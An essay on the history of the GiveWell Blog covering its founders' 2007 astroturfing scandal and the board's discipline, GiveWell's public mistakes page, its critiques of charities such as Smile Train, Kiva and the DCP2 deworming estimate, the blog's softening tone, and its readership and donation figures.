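# The GiveWell Blog: its founders, its arguments, its readers and its part in AI-risk funding

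## The founders, the promise of openness and the deception of December 2007

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the few it judges most cost-effective. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, wrote almost all of the GiveWell Blog at first. The blog began in December 2006, some months before either of them worked on GiveWell full-time. It has published arguments about how to give and accounts of GiveWell's decisions. About a year after the first post, it also published an apology from Karnofsky for promoting GiveWell under a false identity.

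Both founders came from finance. Karnofsky graduated from Harvard in 2003 with a degree in social studies and joined Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund in Connecticut. According to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, he met Hassenfeld, a Columbia graduate, there. In 2006 they formed a giving club of eight friends, all working in finance, who researched charities in their spare time to decide where to donate. They found little public information about what charities did or whether it worked. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), private foundations refused to share their findings with them. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld raised $300,000 from former coworkers and left their jobs to do the research themselves.

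Karnofsky opened the blog with *Nice to meet you* (2006), dated 23 December, before he had told anyone it existed. One purpose was transparency. He complained that he could not work out from Oxfam's website what people were spending donors' money on in Bolivia, or how the Oxfam office made decisions, and he promised more information about GiveWell's thinking than a reasonable person would want. He also hoped to keep readers interested while the main website grew slowly, and to talk people out of beliefs about charity that made no sense to him, such as the idea that giving is self-sacrifice. The writing was full of jokes. In a note that GiveWell later attached to one early post, Hassenfeld disowned the post and recalled that he and Karnofsky had used the blog at that time to experiment, have fun and exaggerate their views.

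By early April 2007 the plan had changed, as Karnofsky explained in *Announcing the Clear Fund* (2007). The friends had first meant to publish their part-time research on a website, and had then considered something like Wikipedia, built from many people's small contributions. They gave up both ideas because useful information was so hard to get, and because large donations gave a funder leverage in asking for it. The Clear Fund would therefore make grants and publish its decisions in a form anyone could use and criticise. Karnofsky still signed himself only "Holden", so that nobody would connect the project with his employer. On 27 April, the day he left the hedge fund, he published three surnames in *The veil of secrecy is lifted. Ladies, the race is on* (2007): his own, Hassenfeld's and that of "MichiganBob", a hedge-fund employee named Bob Elliott who later chaired GiveWell's board.

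GiveWell only reviewed charities until September 2011, when it launched GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving opportunity in any sector. According to *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, the project would get about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million from donors. It was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and became a separate organisation in June 2017. Now called Coefficient Giving, it keeps some of the old blog posts on its website, including Karnofsky's *Challenges of Transparency* (2014). Karnofsky led the organisation until 2023, by the end as co-CEO, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

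### The argument for openness

In June 2007 Karnofsky predicted that GiveWell would attract a record amount of abuse, and he meant this as a promise. GiveWell's *We will be the most criticized grantmaker of all time* (2007) starts from his observation in conversations that charity workers said terrible things about large foundations in private and almost nothing in public, because they needed the money. One reader, a foundation employee, wrote that applicants flattered him and would not tell him how to improve his review process. Another, writing from the nonprofit side, doubted that a junior staff member who asked for honesty could protect a charity from a trustee it offended.

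Karnofsky answered that GiveWell would publish every decision, with its reasoning, on a website where anyone could challenge it, anonymously or under a real name. If GiveWell turned down the best applicant because it resented the applicant's criticism, the charity could point out the flaws in the published review, readers could judge for themselves, and GiveWell would look incompetent. He thought this would limit a funder's "ability to be petty" but not eliminate it. In July he wrote that "The Clear Fund has no secrets" when he posted the minutes and audio recording of a board meeting (GiveWell, 2007).

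He made the argument more fully on 27 December, in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility*. Deciding where to give takes so many judgment calls that a funder can always be wrong, however much it has learned and however hard it works. It cannot find all its errors alone, so it should publish its data and reasoning for other people to challenge, and measure results to test its ideas against the facts. On this view, a foundation that keeps its reasoning confidential is arrogant, because it acts as though it had nothing to learn from outsiders. A charity is also arrogant if it says it is too busy helping people to measure whether it helps.

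Commenters raised good objections to the post. Jeffrey B. pointed out that Bill Gates, Karnofsky's example of arrogance, had advisory boards, expert staff and a lifetime of consultations, so a foundation could be closed to the public and still hear plenty of outside opinion. Another reader thought an open invitation would bring Gates so much bad advice and fraud that sorting through it might not be worth the effort. Karnofsky conceded that he had overstated the point and picked a particularly bad example. He then argued instead that a foundation's secrecy also deprives individual donors of information they could use. This reason is stronger because it holds even if public comment never improves a grant.

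A third critic, Heidi, was director of research at a charity that had applied for one of GiveWell's grants. She wrote that GiveWell was late with its decision and had explained the delay in vague terms. Karnofsky admitted the decision was late and apologised.

### "geremiah", "Holden0" and "Talia"

GiveWell was getting a lot of press that week. On 20 December the New York Times had run Stephanie Strom's profile, *2 Young Hedge-Fund Veterans Stir Up the World of Philanthropy* (2007), which presented the founders, both 26, as men who had given up six-figure incomes to rank charities. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC covered them the same day.

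On 30 December Karnofsky, posting as "geremiah", asked the members of Ask MetaFilter, the question-and-answer section of a large community website, to help him find a good charity. He replied as "Holden0" with a link to GiveWell, then returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and mark that reply as the best answer. According to the blog Createquity, he later argued, still as "geremiah", with one of the site's administrators, who discovered the deception and made it public.

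This kind of promotion, in which interested parties pose as independent admirers, is known as astroturfing. GiveWell later published what it calls a complete list of its own astroturfing, all from December 2007. Besides the MetaFilter exchange, Karnofsky had written two comments as "geremiah" on Lifehacker and one as "Research24" on the Wall Street Journal's site. He had also sent ten emails in the name of a staff member, Teel Lidow, urging bloggers to write about GiveWell. The founders had each left seven comments on various sites under their real names without making their connection to GiveWell clear.

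Karnofsky apologised on the blog on 31 December in *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing* (Karnofsky, 2007), blaming bad judgment and perhaps lack of sleep. He said he had wanted readers to judge his comments on their merits and not dismiss them as plugs, and that he had not meant to hide who had posted the GiveWell link. Two MetaFilter moderators, Jessamyn and Josh Millard, answered him within the hour. Jessamyn did not believe the last claim, because Karnofsky could have stated his connection in his user profile or in the answer itself. Millard observed that nobody switches between accounts through a whole conversation by accident, and Karnofsky agreed that he had asked the question knowing he would answer it.

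The apology also made the emails sound milder than they were. Karnofsky wrote that he had sent them from a handle that did not identify him, but he had used a colleague's name, which a commenter called impersonation. Others were angrier about his anonymous attacks on rivals such as Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities using their tax forms.

That afternoon, Karnofsky replied to Millard and added that he and Hassenfeld had otherwise used their own names. On the same day, Hassenfeld used his girlfriend's name, "Talia", to recommend GiveWell to someone on MNSpeak, a Minneapolis site, who was asking where to donate. He didn't tell the board about this until the following week, according to a New York Times story that a MetaFilter user quoted in the thread *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (2011).

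The board met by conference call on 3 January 2008. In a statement that GiveWell (2008) posted on the blog three days later, it condemned the deception as "indefensible". The board removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, made him a program officer (a researcher who did not run the organisation), required him to take professional training and imposed an unspecified "financial penalty". It promised a rule requiring staff and directors always to disclose their affiliation, and offered refunds to everyone who had donated since 1 December. On 11 January, after Hassenfeld's admission, the board added a paragraph to the statement penalising him too. GiveWell's *Updated* (2008) gave his fine as $5,000. He kept his post as program officer.

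The board fined each founder $5,000, taken directly from salary, according to its list of questions and answers, which GiveWell keeps online. Hassenfeld's money went to increase GiveWell's grants, and Karnofsky's paid for his own training. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Maker Disciplines Second Founder for Deception* (2008) gave the same figure for Karnofsky by 15 January. Alliance magazine, which covers philanthropy, called the amount of Karnofsky's fine undisclosed. The board's first statement had left it out, which annoyed readers who asked about it the same night.

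Many people thought he should have lost his job. Before the board announced its decision, Lucy Bernholz, a board member, put the question to her readers in *What would you do?* (2008). One reader proposed dismissing both founders and then asking GiveWell's funders whether they still wanted the project, which could go on without the men who had damaged it. A commenter on the board's statement asked why poor judgment should disqualify an executive director but not a program officer, and whether a board that reasoned this way could advise donors about anything. *Should Donors Still Support GiveWell?* (2008), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reported a blog post by Kelly Kleiman, who attacked the Hewlett Foundation for only waiting to see what happened when a group that judged charities on their transparency had itself been deceptive. Jeff Trexler argued that by affirming the offender's value,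 the board had taught anyone who might discover a future breach that a quiet complaint to the leadership would achieve little.

Elliott, the chairman, and Greg Jensen, the treasurer, defended Karnofsky in a separate note. They called both the concealment and his offer of money to smooth things over indefensible, but said they had known him as direct, honest and ready to admit and correct his faults, and they rejected the charge that he was in it for the money. Outsiders could not check this character reference from people who had worked with him. The practical case for keeping him was stronger. GiveWell had promised five grants by December 2007 and had paid only three, so charities and donors were waiting for research the founders had not finished. One supporter wrote that firing Karnofsky would damage the project for the sake of purging it. In July 2008, Createquity found the lapses disturbing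 but argued that a year of research, documented to a degree almost never seen in public, still deserved to be read. Readers could judge that research without trusting the founders, which was Karnofsky's original argument for publishing it, but none of these defenses answered Trexler's criticism.

In September 2008 the board made Karnofsky its secretary again but did not restore him as executive director (GiveWell, *Clear Fund Board Meeting*, 2008).

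### The mistakes page

By July 2008 GiveWell had added a sidebar to its website titled "Our Shortcomings", describing the affair and other errors. This grew into the mistakes page, a public list of GiveWell's failures divided into major and smaller issues. Each entry has a date, a title, a passage headed "How we fell short" and another on what GiveWell did about it. If a problem continues, GiveWell adds dated updates.

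Most entries are about ordinary office failures. The 2015 version of the page, which GiveWell still keeps online, lists one as a major issue under the title "Failed to track website traffic/statistics" and dates it from May to 22 December 2008. On 22 December the staff discovered that they had recorded no visits to their site since May. Nobody had checked because they had not been treating traffic as an important measure. The data could not be recovered, and more than a year later the gap was still hampering GiveWell's attempts to review its own progress. The staff restarted the tracking at once, began to check it more regularly and planned to review the main website figures every quarter.

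That entry is no longer on the page. In 2026 the page, which GiveWell (2025) had last updated in November 2025, listed 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones, including one on the blog's tone. The first major issue is about openness. Since 2016 GiveWell has left most of its reviews of possible programs in internal documents that nobody had found time to make publishable. In 2018 it said it would make progress in 2020, but in 2023 it admitted that it had posted no update in 2020. By November 2025 it was publishing far more, with 50 pages on individual grants in eight months, but 22 such pages had missed its three-month target, including eight for grants it had approved more than six months earlier. An outsider could hardly have compiled this record, and because the promises are dated, readers can see which ones GiveWell kept.

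GiveWell also decides what belongs on the list. It now includes errors that might affect how people see its work, especially any that might make a donor reconsider, and leaves out those that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth. Of the twelve major issues in the 2015 version, five are still listed as major, one has moved to the smaller issues and six are gone. Removing the entry on web statistics fits the new rule reasonably well. Two other deletions fit it badly, because much of the harm fell on charities: the first year's grant applications, which applicants found extremely burdensome, and the missed deadlines Heidi had complained about. The current page links to older versions, so readers can find the deleted entries if they know to look.

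GiveWell's entry on December 2007 has become franker over time. In 2015 GiveWell excused the poorly disclosed comments by saying that the founders had at least used their real first names. GiveWell (2024) says instead that they withheld their full names and their connection to GiveWell. In both versions GiveWell adds that it released the audio of the board meeting, but not that it cut part of the recording. It explains the cut on its page for the January meeting, *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008), saying that on legal advice it removed the executive session in which the directors discussed the staff's performance.

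Outsiders discovered some of what GiveWell confessed. A MetaFilter administrator caught "geremiah", and a commenter on the blog found the "Research24" comment after the board had met. Karnofsky did not remember writing that comment but recognised the language as his own. GiveWell's list of mistakes includes only errors that someone has noticed and GiveWell has chosen to include, so its length does not measure how often GiveWell goes wrong. Giving What We Can, another organisation that promotes effective giving, has a similar page, *Our mistakes*, which advises readers to look directly at the organisation's work as well.

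## What the posts argued, and how their voice changed after 2014

In the blog's first years, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld often wrote about other charities and were seldom polite about them. They argued that donors can learn almost nothing from a charity's overhead, that most charities cannot show that they help anyone, and that even a good charity may have no use for another donation. They made these arguments most often in November and December 2009, when GiveWell published 59 posts.

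### The case against celebrated charities

Overhead is what a charity spends on administration and fundraising, and many donors took a low figure as a sign of quality. Karnofsky mocked the idea from the start. In *OK, Straw Man, the gloves are off* (January 2007), he imagined a charity that spent 99 cents of every dollar on children in need by hiring singers to perform '80s hits for them. He was calmer in *The worst way to pick a charity* (2009), where he compared the method to choosing a doctor by the share of revenue spent on medicine and noted that charities largely decide for themselves what to report as overhead. By then GuideStar and Charity Navigator, the best-known sources of such figures, agreed that donors needed more information.

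Ian Turner, a regular commenter, imagined a charity that spends 80% of its money planning how to distribute vaccines and 20% distributing them. If the planning makes each remaining dollar five times as effective, the charity achieves as much as if it had spent everything on distribution. GiveWell still saw one use for overhead figures, since an extreme one can expose a scam.

Smile Train, which pays for cleft surgery in poor countries, advertised operations at $250 each. In GiveWell's *Smile Train* (2009), Karnofsky checked the price against the charity's tax return. Smile Train claimed 90,000 to 95,000 operations in 2008 and had spent about $85 million, or roughly $900 an operation. Less than half of the spending went directly to surgery. Some of the rest went to groups that flew in American surgeons, a method Smile Train presented as too expensive in its own charts. When Karnofsky asked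 about this in 2006, he was told that there were too few local doctors. Smile Train was already paying for as many $250 operations as it could, so a new donation would probably buy something else.

A donor named Sonya insisted in the comments that the average was $250. Turner replied that at that price the year's spending would have bought 346,000 operations. Another reader had already found the likely explanation on Smile Train's website: $250 was its average contribution to a partner hospital, which paid much of the remaining cost. The figure could therefore be accurate and still mislead a donor who thought $250 bought one more operation. Karnofsky's $900 was not the price of one more operation either, since it included training, publicity and grants. His more important claim was that new donations paid for no extra surgery at all, which he acknowledged was a guess. GiveWell reported that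 Smile Train took the charts down within two days but kept the $250 claim.

GiveWell was just as stubborn about Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs in poor countries. David Roodman, an economist at the Center for Global Development, had started the argument in early October 2009. GiveWell then published two Kiva diagrams side by side, which described different arrangements. One came from Kiva's page for lenders and the other from a flyer for the local lending institutions it worked with. Kiva rewrote its explanation on 15 October. In the Center for Global Development's *Kiva Revamps How It Explains Itself to Users* (2009), Roodman described the change as a response to his earlier post and sent readers to GiveWell's pair of images to see the old version.

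A month later another blogger suggested moving on, and GiveWell refused in *Not our last word on the Kiva controversy*. GiveWell guessed that most users still believed they were making interest-free loans to people they had picked. Their money actually went to lending institutions that charged the borrowers interest, so the users' forgone interest was in effect a gift to those institutions. In December, GiveWell reported in *LAPO (Kiva partner) and financial vs. social success* that Kiva's largest partner was very profitable and that there was good reason to doubt its social impact. Kiva suspended the partnership the following May.

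VillageReach, a vaccine-logistics charity in Mozambique and then GiveWell's top-rated organisation, had a good answer to the question of what it would do with more money. GiveWell explained in December 2009 that VillageReach could already afford to expand into one of two northern areas. About $400,000 more would cover both for a year, and VillageReach projected that it would need another $1.2 million over three years. If donations passed $1.5 million, GiveWell would expect plans for further expansion, and above $2.5 million it would probably suspend its recommendation. Donors could later compare what VillageReach did with what it had planned.

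On 28 December GiveWell published *Celebrated charities that we don't recommend*, filed under names including UNICEF, the Acumen Fund and the Worldwide Fistula Fund. It had major concerns about every charity listed and could not find the information to settle them. Those unresolved concerns were a reason to give elsewhere, but the post conflated this with evidence that a programme had failed.

Some of the harshest posts also expressed doubt. A day earlier Karnofsky had asked why charities such as Heifer International give poor families livestock instead of cash, since a family that needed a cow could buy one. He speculated that such programmes might exist only because they appeal to donors, admitted he had found no facts to support some of the allegations against them, and ended by asking, "What am I missing?"

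### The deworming correction

GiveWell's most careful criticism was of a published number. In 2006 the Disease Control Priorities Project, a joint venture of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies, issued a large report, known as DCP2, that ranked health programmes by cost. According to the report, only hygiene promotion was cheaper than treating children for worms caught from soil, which cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a unit that counts healthy years lost to illness or early death.

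GiveWell corresponded with six scholars over several months before it obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. It found five errors and described them in September 2011 in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. Nearly all the calculated benefit came from preventing one symptom, the cognitive impairment that roundworm can cause. The spreadsheet's creator had counted every child at risk of this impairment as impaired, when only 5% were, which made it look 20 times as common as it was. The creator had also applied a count meant for a million children to a group of 208,530, which inflated the rate by about another factor of five. Together, these two errors made 22% of Latin American schoolchildren appear impaired, when the correct share was about 0.23%.

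The severity was wrong too, because an official table had swapped two symptoms of roundworm. It gave losing five to ten IQ points a score of 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where death is 1. GiveWell had become suspicious when it multiplied 0.463 by 22% of the region's 110 million schoolchildren and got 11.2 million DALYs a year, far more than the official worldwide total for roundworm of 915,000.

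The other two errors concerned whipworm. The spreadsheet's creator had swapped two of the disease's severity scores and entered one symptom's duration as 0.05 years instead of a full year. In November, GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* showed how much the result changed with each correction.

| Calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
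| Roundworm severity corrected, nothing else | $23.92 |
| Both headcount errors and whipworm severity corrected, roundworm severity still wrong | $256 |
| All four corrected | $529 |
| Whipworm duration corrected as well | $326 |
| Lifelong effects added | $138 |

Correcting the roundworm score multiplied the original figure by seven, but making the same correction after fixing the headcounts only doubled it. An outsider who found one error could not have known how much it mattered without finding the others.

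The corrected figure of $326.43 was almost a hundred times the published $3.41, but GiveWell thought it was too high. Its own best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80, and it still considered deworming highly promising. GiveWell had sent a draft to the people who produced the original estimate, and they confirmed the major errors. It also admitted that it had once cited the $3.41 figure itself, and that it had missed one of the five errors and mishandled the long-term effects in its first email to the spreadsheet's creator.

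GiveWell's conclusions from this were more debatable. It became reluctant to rely at all on DCP2 figures that it could not check, and thought that explicit cost estimates should play a small part in choosing among its top charities. Nick Beckstead, a commenter, thought this went too far. He saw only a 10% chance that simple mistakes had thrown off another highly rated DCP2 estimate by a factor of 100. Will Crouch, now known as Will MacAskill, argued that such cheap improvements were a reason to fund more of this research, and that someone who looks only for evidence against a programme should expect to find some. The second point is persuasive here, since GiveWell had picked this estimate partly because it looked too good. Carl Shulman suggested paying independent "red teams" to look for flaws in the existing estimates. GiveWell replied that they would catch blunders, but that a simple estimate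 would remain unreliable and a complex one would be too hard for outside experts to check.

GiveWell has since changed its mind about the role of these estimates. In October 2023 it published a post titled *Cost-effectiveness is generally the most important factor in our recommendations*.

### GiveWell's verdict on its tone, and its critics' verdict on GiveWell

In December 2009 GiveWell defended its negative posts, saying it criticised charities only to show donors how much more good they could do elsewhere. The science writer Razib Khan discussed the same habit in *The short sellers of philanthropy?*, a title that compares GiveWell to investors who bet on a share price falling. By July 2010 GiveWell had decided that its tone was a mistake.

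GiveWell's entry on its mistakes page, "2006 to 2011: Tone issues", uses *Celebrated charities* as the example. GiveWell stands by the posts that *Celebrated charities* summarised, but concedes that the summaries made it sound confident that the charities were doing no good, when it lacked the information to be confident in them. It also complains that readers "often misunderstand us", which is a little unfair because the title it chose encouraged the misunderstanding. In July 2010 it resolved to show charities any post they might find negative before publishing it, as it had always done with its charity reviews, so that they could suggest corrections to facts and tone. In April 2024 it added a note above the old post saying that the listed organisations might be doing good work.

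Showing drafts to their subjects probably prevents errors, as it helped to do with the deworming post. It also gives the subjects a say in the wording. In the 2015 version of its mistakes page, GiveWell regretted that in spring 2011 it had often spent a lot of time negotiating the language of reviews with charities, most of which it did not expect to rate highly.

Outsiders objected to the ideas as well as the tone. In *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism*, Berger and Penna (2013) argued that the logic of the movement GiveWell had helped to form leads to moralistic, top-down philanthropy that can kill the altruism it is meant to encourage. Ken Berger ran Charity Navigator, and GiveWell had praised him in a December 2009 post, *Kudos to Ken Berger*.

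GiveWell had already faced a version of this objection in the comments on the Smile Train post. A reader named Stacy asked whether children with clefts were less worthy of life than children at risk of malaria. GiveWell answered that a donor could think bed nets were a better use of money without believing that. This addressed the charge of callousness, but not Berger and Penna's claim about motivation. An argument about priorities can't settle the factual question of whether people give less after hearing that their favourite cause is a poor choice.

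In spring 2024 the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in Wired. He accused GiveWell of advertising the lives its charities save without mentioning the harms they cause. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called the article a mighty takedown, though he also thought the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reply was sensible. In Crary's (2024) restatement, some programmes that effective altruists promoted for years may do more harm than good. That is a much stronger charge than leaving harms out, because proving it requires showing how large the harms are as well as that they exist.

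One of Wenar's examples was people fishing with insecticide-treated bed nets, which may deplete fish stocks. GiveWell had discussed this nine years earlier in *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015), a response to a New York Times article. It wrote that its estimates already allowed for people who caught malaria because they did not sleep under their nets. It also noted that the newspaper had cited just one study on fishing, of villages on Lake Tanganyika, and none that directly linked the nets to falling stocks. So GiveWell had not hidden this harm, although few donors in 2024 would have come across a blog post from 2015.

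Wenar followed the article with an *Open Letter to Young EAs*, where a commenter objected that he had asked readers to picture the harm a donation might do but had ignored the children likely to die of malaria if his article persuaded people not to give. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that donors should stop giving. It doesn't refute Wenar's narrower complaint, since a charity evaluator can state the harms next to the benefits and still recommend the charity.

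### Fewer posts, and a different kind of post

GiveWell keeps a list of its blog posts, and the version updated in February 2025 gives these totals:

| Year | Posts | Year | Posts | Year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 153 | 2013 | 66 | 2019 | 26 |
| 2008 | 95 | 2014 | 58 | 2020 | 23 |
| 2009 | 143 | 2015 | 68 | 2021 | 14 |
| 2010 | 83 | 2016 | 35 | 2022 | 17 |
| 2011 | 73 | 2017 | 38 | 2023 | 19 |
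| 2012 | 64 | 2018 | 27 | 2024 | 43 |

The totals are minimums because the list omits at least one post, the 2015 one on fishing with bed nets. The steepest fall came after 2009, well before Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell. The drop in 2016 came mostly from Open Philanthropy's posts moving to its own blog, while GiveWell kept writing about its own work roughly as often as before. Judging by their titles, about 35 of the 68 posts in 2015 were about Open Philanthropy's work, on subjects such as geomagnetic storms, criminal justice and science funding.

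The recovery in 2024 is also smaller than it looks, because eight of the 43 posts were monthly updates and four were open threads for readers' questions. The length of the blog's archive suggests up to 80 more posts between February 2025 and early December 2026, which would be about the same rate as in 2024.

The posts changed more than their number did. In the early ones, the founders argued in public with each other and with their board. In *Tough calls*, posted on Christmas Day 2007, one of them described a five-hour board meeting with heated arguments and "a couple car chases", after which the founders had reversed their position on two of the three causes under discussion. In 2026, GiveWell's feed shows some posts signed "GiveWell Staff", and the monthly updates all open with the same paragraph. Many other posts introduce podcast episodes in which Hassenfeld interviews a colleague about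 malaria, clubfoot or family planning. In one late-2026 post, GiveWell asks readers to give to its All Grants Fund.

The personal voice began to disappear much earlier than 2014, at least in the titles. In 2007 about 22 titles used "I", "me" or "my", including *My personal experience with diarrhea* and *I'm basically fine with investing in evil*. Only three did in 2008 and 2009 combined, and none of the 207 titles from 2017 to 2024 did. Titles are a crude guide, though. Karnofsky's posts from late 2009 have impersonal titles but are full of first-person opinion.

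GiveWell kept attacking well-known charities for longer, with posts on the Central Asia Institute in 2011 and mothers2mothers in 2012. From 2017 to 2024, nearly every charity named in a title was one that GiveWell had funded, recommended or considered, and the bad news was about GiveWell's own choices. In 2018 it revised the status of No Lean Season, a programme it had recommended, and in 2019 it reported that the charity running the programme was shutting it down.

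GiveWell says it softened its tone to be more accurate, and this is convincing for the posts on charities it does not recommend. A reader of *Celebrated charities* could easily have come away believing something GiveWell did not know to be true. But GiveWell can criticize charities and still be accurate. The Smile Train post would have been better with more caution and a reply from the charity, and donors would still have learned that their $250 did not buy an operation. GiveWell now rarely writes posts of that kind, perhaps because it is a large funder with many partners, or because Karnofsky, who wrote the sharpest ones, has left.

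There is some evidence that GiveWell also became less forthcoming about itself. In December 2009 it told readers that it tried to answer every substantive critical comment. Vipul Naik, its former ombudsman, records in *GiveWell* that a comment he left in June 2016 was answered in July, after two email reminders that he allows may have been unnecessary. A more serious case came about a decade after the DCP2 correction, when the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* questioned why GiveWell assumed that deworming's effect on income stays constant when the data suggested that it fades. GiveWell told the institute that it had never publicly explained or defended the choice, which was the kind of opacity it had criticised in DCP2. It later accepted that allowing for the fading would probably lower its estimate, though by less than the institute thought.

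But GiveWell has also become more systematic about looking for its own errors. In January 2013 it published a guest post by David Barry, who had found mistakes in its spreadsheets, and in 2022 it ran a contest for critiques of its cost estimates. In 2023 it red-teamed its own top charities, looking for errors as Shulman had wanted someone to do with DCP2. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark 2025) reports four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. By GiveWell's rough estimate, fixing these problems added about $37 million in grants in 2024 and prevented about $20 million, out of some $340 million.

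Clark sent that announcement to a mailing list where GiveWell has posted about 1,600 notices of new material. In October 2023, GiveWell also used the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to answer a critic of its work on iron fortification, and it did not include the answer in its list of blog posts. Someone who counted only blog posts would miss both, as might a donor who read only the blog. GiveWell said in 2025 that its research pages are often too long and complex for anyone but a researcher.

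## Who read the blog, and its part in forming effective altruism

GiveWell has published many figures about its audience but has rarely separated the blog from the rest of its website. On 7 January 2010, GiveWell (2010) posted a chart of monthly visits to the main site and the blog combined. Most of 2008 was missing because of a tracking failure that GiveWell later listed among its mistakes. GiveWell had also cut off the top of the highest peak to keep the other months legible. That peak was on 20 December 2007, when the New York Times profile appeared, so it reflected newspaper readers more than regular ones.

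On 3 February GiveWell compared its website traffic with that of Charity Navigator and GuideStar. Eight days later, its *Self-evaluation* described GiveWell's traffic as still a fraction of theirs and its impact as small. GiveWell's traffic then nearly doubled in 2010, mainly because more people found the site through unpaid search results.

Growth later slowed and then reversed. GiveWell reported that website traffic, excluding visitors who clicked on Google adverts, rose about 25% in the first three quarters of 2015 and 10% in the first quarter of 2016. It was flat in 2017. *GiveWell's money moved and web traffic in 2018* (GiveWell, 2019) reported that the number of unique visitors fell by 22% in 2018. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic, put visits to the whole site at 212,700 in November 2025, about a quarter of Charity Navigator's 803,700.

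None of these posts gives the blog's subscriber count. Comments are a crude substitute, and the traffic posts had few. Five readers commented on the January 2010 figures and one on an April 2011 update. The same names recur in the comments, including Ian Turner and Vipul Naik, who each later wrote a guest post.

### Why donations are a poor measure of readers

Donations grew about 400-fold between 2010 and January 2026, while the blog came to publish fewer posts a year. GiveWell tracked just over $1 million in 2009, though donors had pledged or given over 30% of it in 2008 (Karnofsky, 2011, *GiveWell's plan for 2011*). The total passed $1.5 million in 2010, and GiveWell reported $5.3 million for 2011. It raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). The last figure includes money for GiveWell's own operations, while the earlier ones measure money moved, so they are not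 strictly comparable.

In 2010, two people who had followed GiveWell's work for a long time gave about $460,000 between them, after giving only $10,000 to its top charities the year before. New donors gave $387,585. GiveWell (2011) traced $56,672 of this to search engines, $30,903 to the philosopher Peter Singer, $19,691 to word of mouth and $18,517 to its Google adverts. It had no source for about half of the new donors' money.

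GiveWell also asked people who used its site in 2010 where they had heard of it. Among those who answered, 38% named Singer's outreach, 25% word of mouth or links from other sites, 23% the media and 13% search. The reported categories did not include the blog, although someone who followed a link might well have landed on a post. More traffic did not always bring more money. After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, GiveWell (2011) saw a jump in visits and in the number of donations through its website, but not in the total given. About 60 donors followed its advice to support Doctors Without Borders, giving roughly $3,000 in total.

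GiveWell's rivals had many more users. In 2010 Charity Navigator handled about 30 times as many online donations as GiveWell. GiveWell's donations were larger, averaging about $450 compared with about $100, so their total came to 13% of Charity Navigator's. GiveWell argued that each of its donations probably reflected a bigger change of mind, because it recommended ten charities while Charity Navigator gave its top rating to more than 1,600. This is plausible, and GiveWell was also much stricter about what it counted. HuffPost's *Billions of Dollars Donated by Millions of Users* (2012) credited Charity Navigator with influencing $5 billion to $10 billion a year through some 3 million visitors. That is between $1,700 and $3,300 a visitor, which looks more like their total giving than the amount that ratings changed.

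Until late 2017 GiveWell did little to promote itself beyond courting large donors, buying some adverts and answering journalists. The donations it directed to charities, excluding Open Philanthropy's, had stayed at about $43 million a year since 2015, so it decided to build an outreach team and in 2018 and 2019 hired three people to lead it. In *Outreach Update for Board*, Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022) could tie only about $10 million of the $104 million growth in 2021 directly to outreach. Another $53 million was a single gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They thought most growth came from GiveWell's reputation and from rising interest in effective giving. Donors commonly told them they had heard of GiveWell through books by Singer and MacAskill, friends, podcasts, the New York Times or other people's blogs, such as Marginal Revolution. Arjmand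 and Hassenfeld did not list GiveWell's own blog among these common sources.

Figures in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) show that the money and the number of donors have since moved in opposite directions. The figures exclude gifts made directly to charities and the large commitments from Coefficient Giving.

| Donations through GiveWell | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | $216 million | $496 million |
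| Given by donors of $1 million or more | $113 million | $360 million |
| Donors of $1 million or more | 18 | 39 |
| All donors, except anonymous ones | 41,862 | 35,098 |

Donors who gave $1 million or more accounted for 88% of the increase. A few dozen people could have produced nearly all of it, even if the blog was losing readers.

### Donors who do not compare charities

The Hewlett Foundation, which had supported GiveWell since its early years, also found this audience limited when it tried to reach donors on a larger scale. In 2006 it had started the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, which also funded Charity Navigator and GuideStar. Hewlett wanted good information about charities' performance to influence a tenth of individual giving in the United States, or $20 billion, by 2015. It then paid Hope Consulting to study donors. *Money for Good* found that few of them did any research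 before giving, and that those who did wanted simple information from the charity itself. Hassenfeld discussed the study on the blog in July 2010. In April 2014 Hewlett announced that it was closing the initiative, citing the study and a discouraging outside evaluation.

Karnofsky responded on the blog that August. He was grateful to Hewlett for supporting GiveWell when it was obscure and controversial, and he thought closing the initiative might be right, but he disagreed with the reasons. He thought the donations GiveWell would influence in the coming years would more than justify the $12 million Hewlett had spent on the whole initiative. GiveWell moved $13 million in donations in 2014 alone, not counting Good Ventures.

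The comparison overstates the impact of both organisations, because it credits Hewlett with everything GiveWell achieved and counts each dollar moved as a dollar of benefit. Hassenfeld had been more careful in 2011, when he asked new donors of $10,000 or more where they had given before. He estimated that 32% of their money was new to charity and that 38% would otherwise have gone to organisations GiveWell already considered better than average. The benefit of moving money between charities depends on how much better the recommended one is, which he admitted was much harder to work out.

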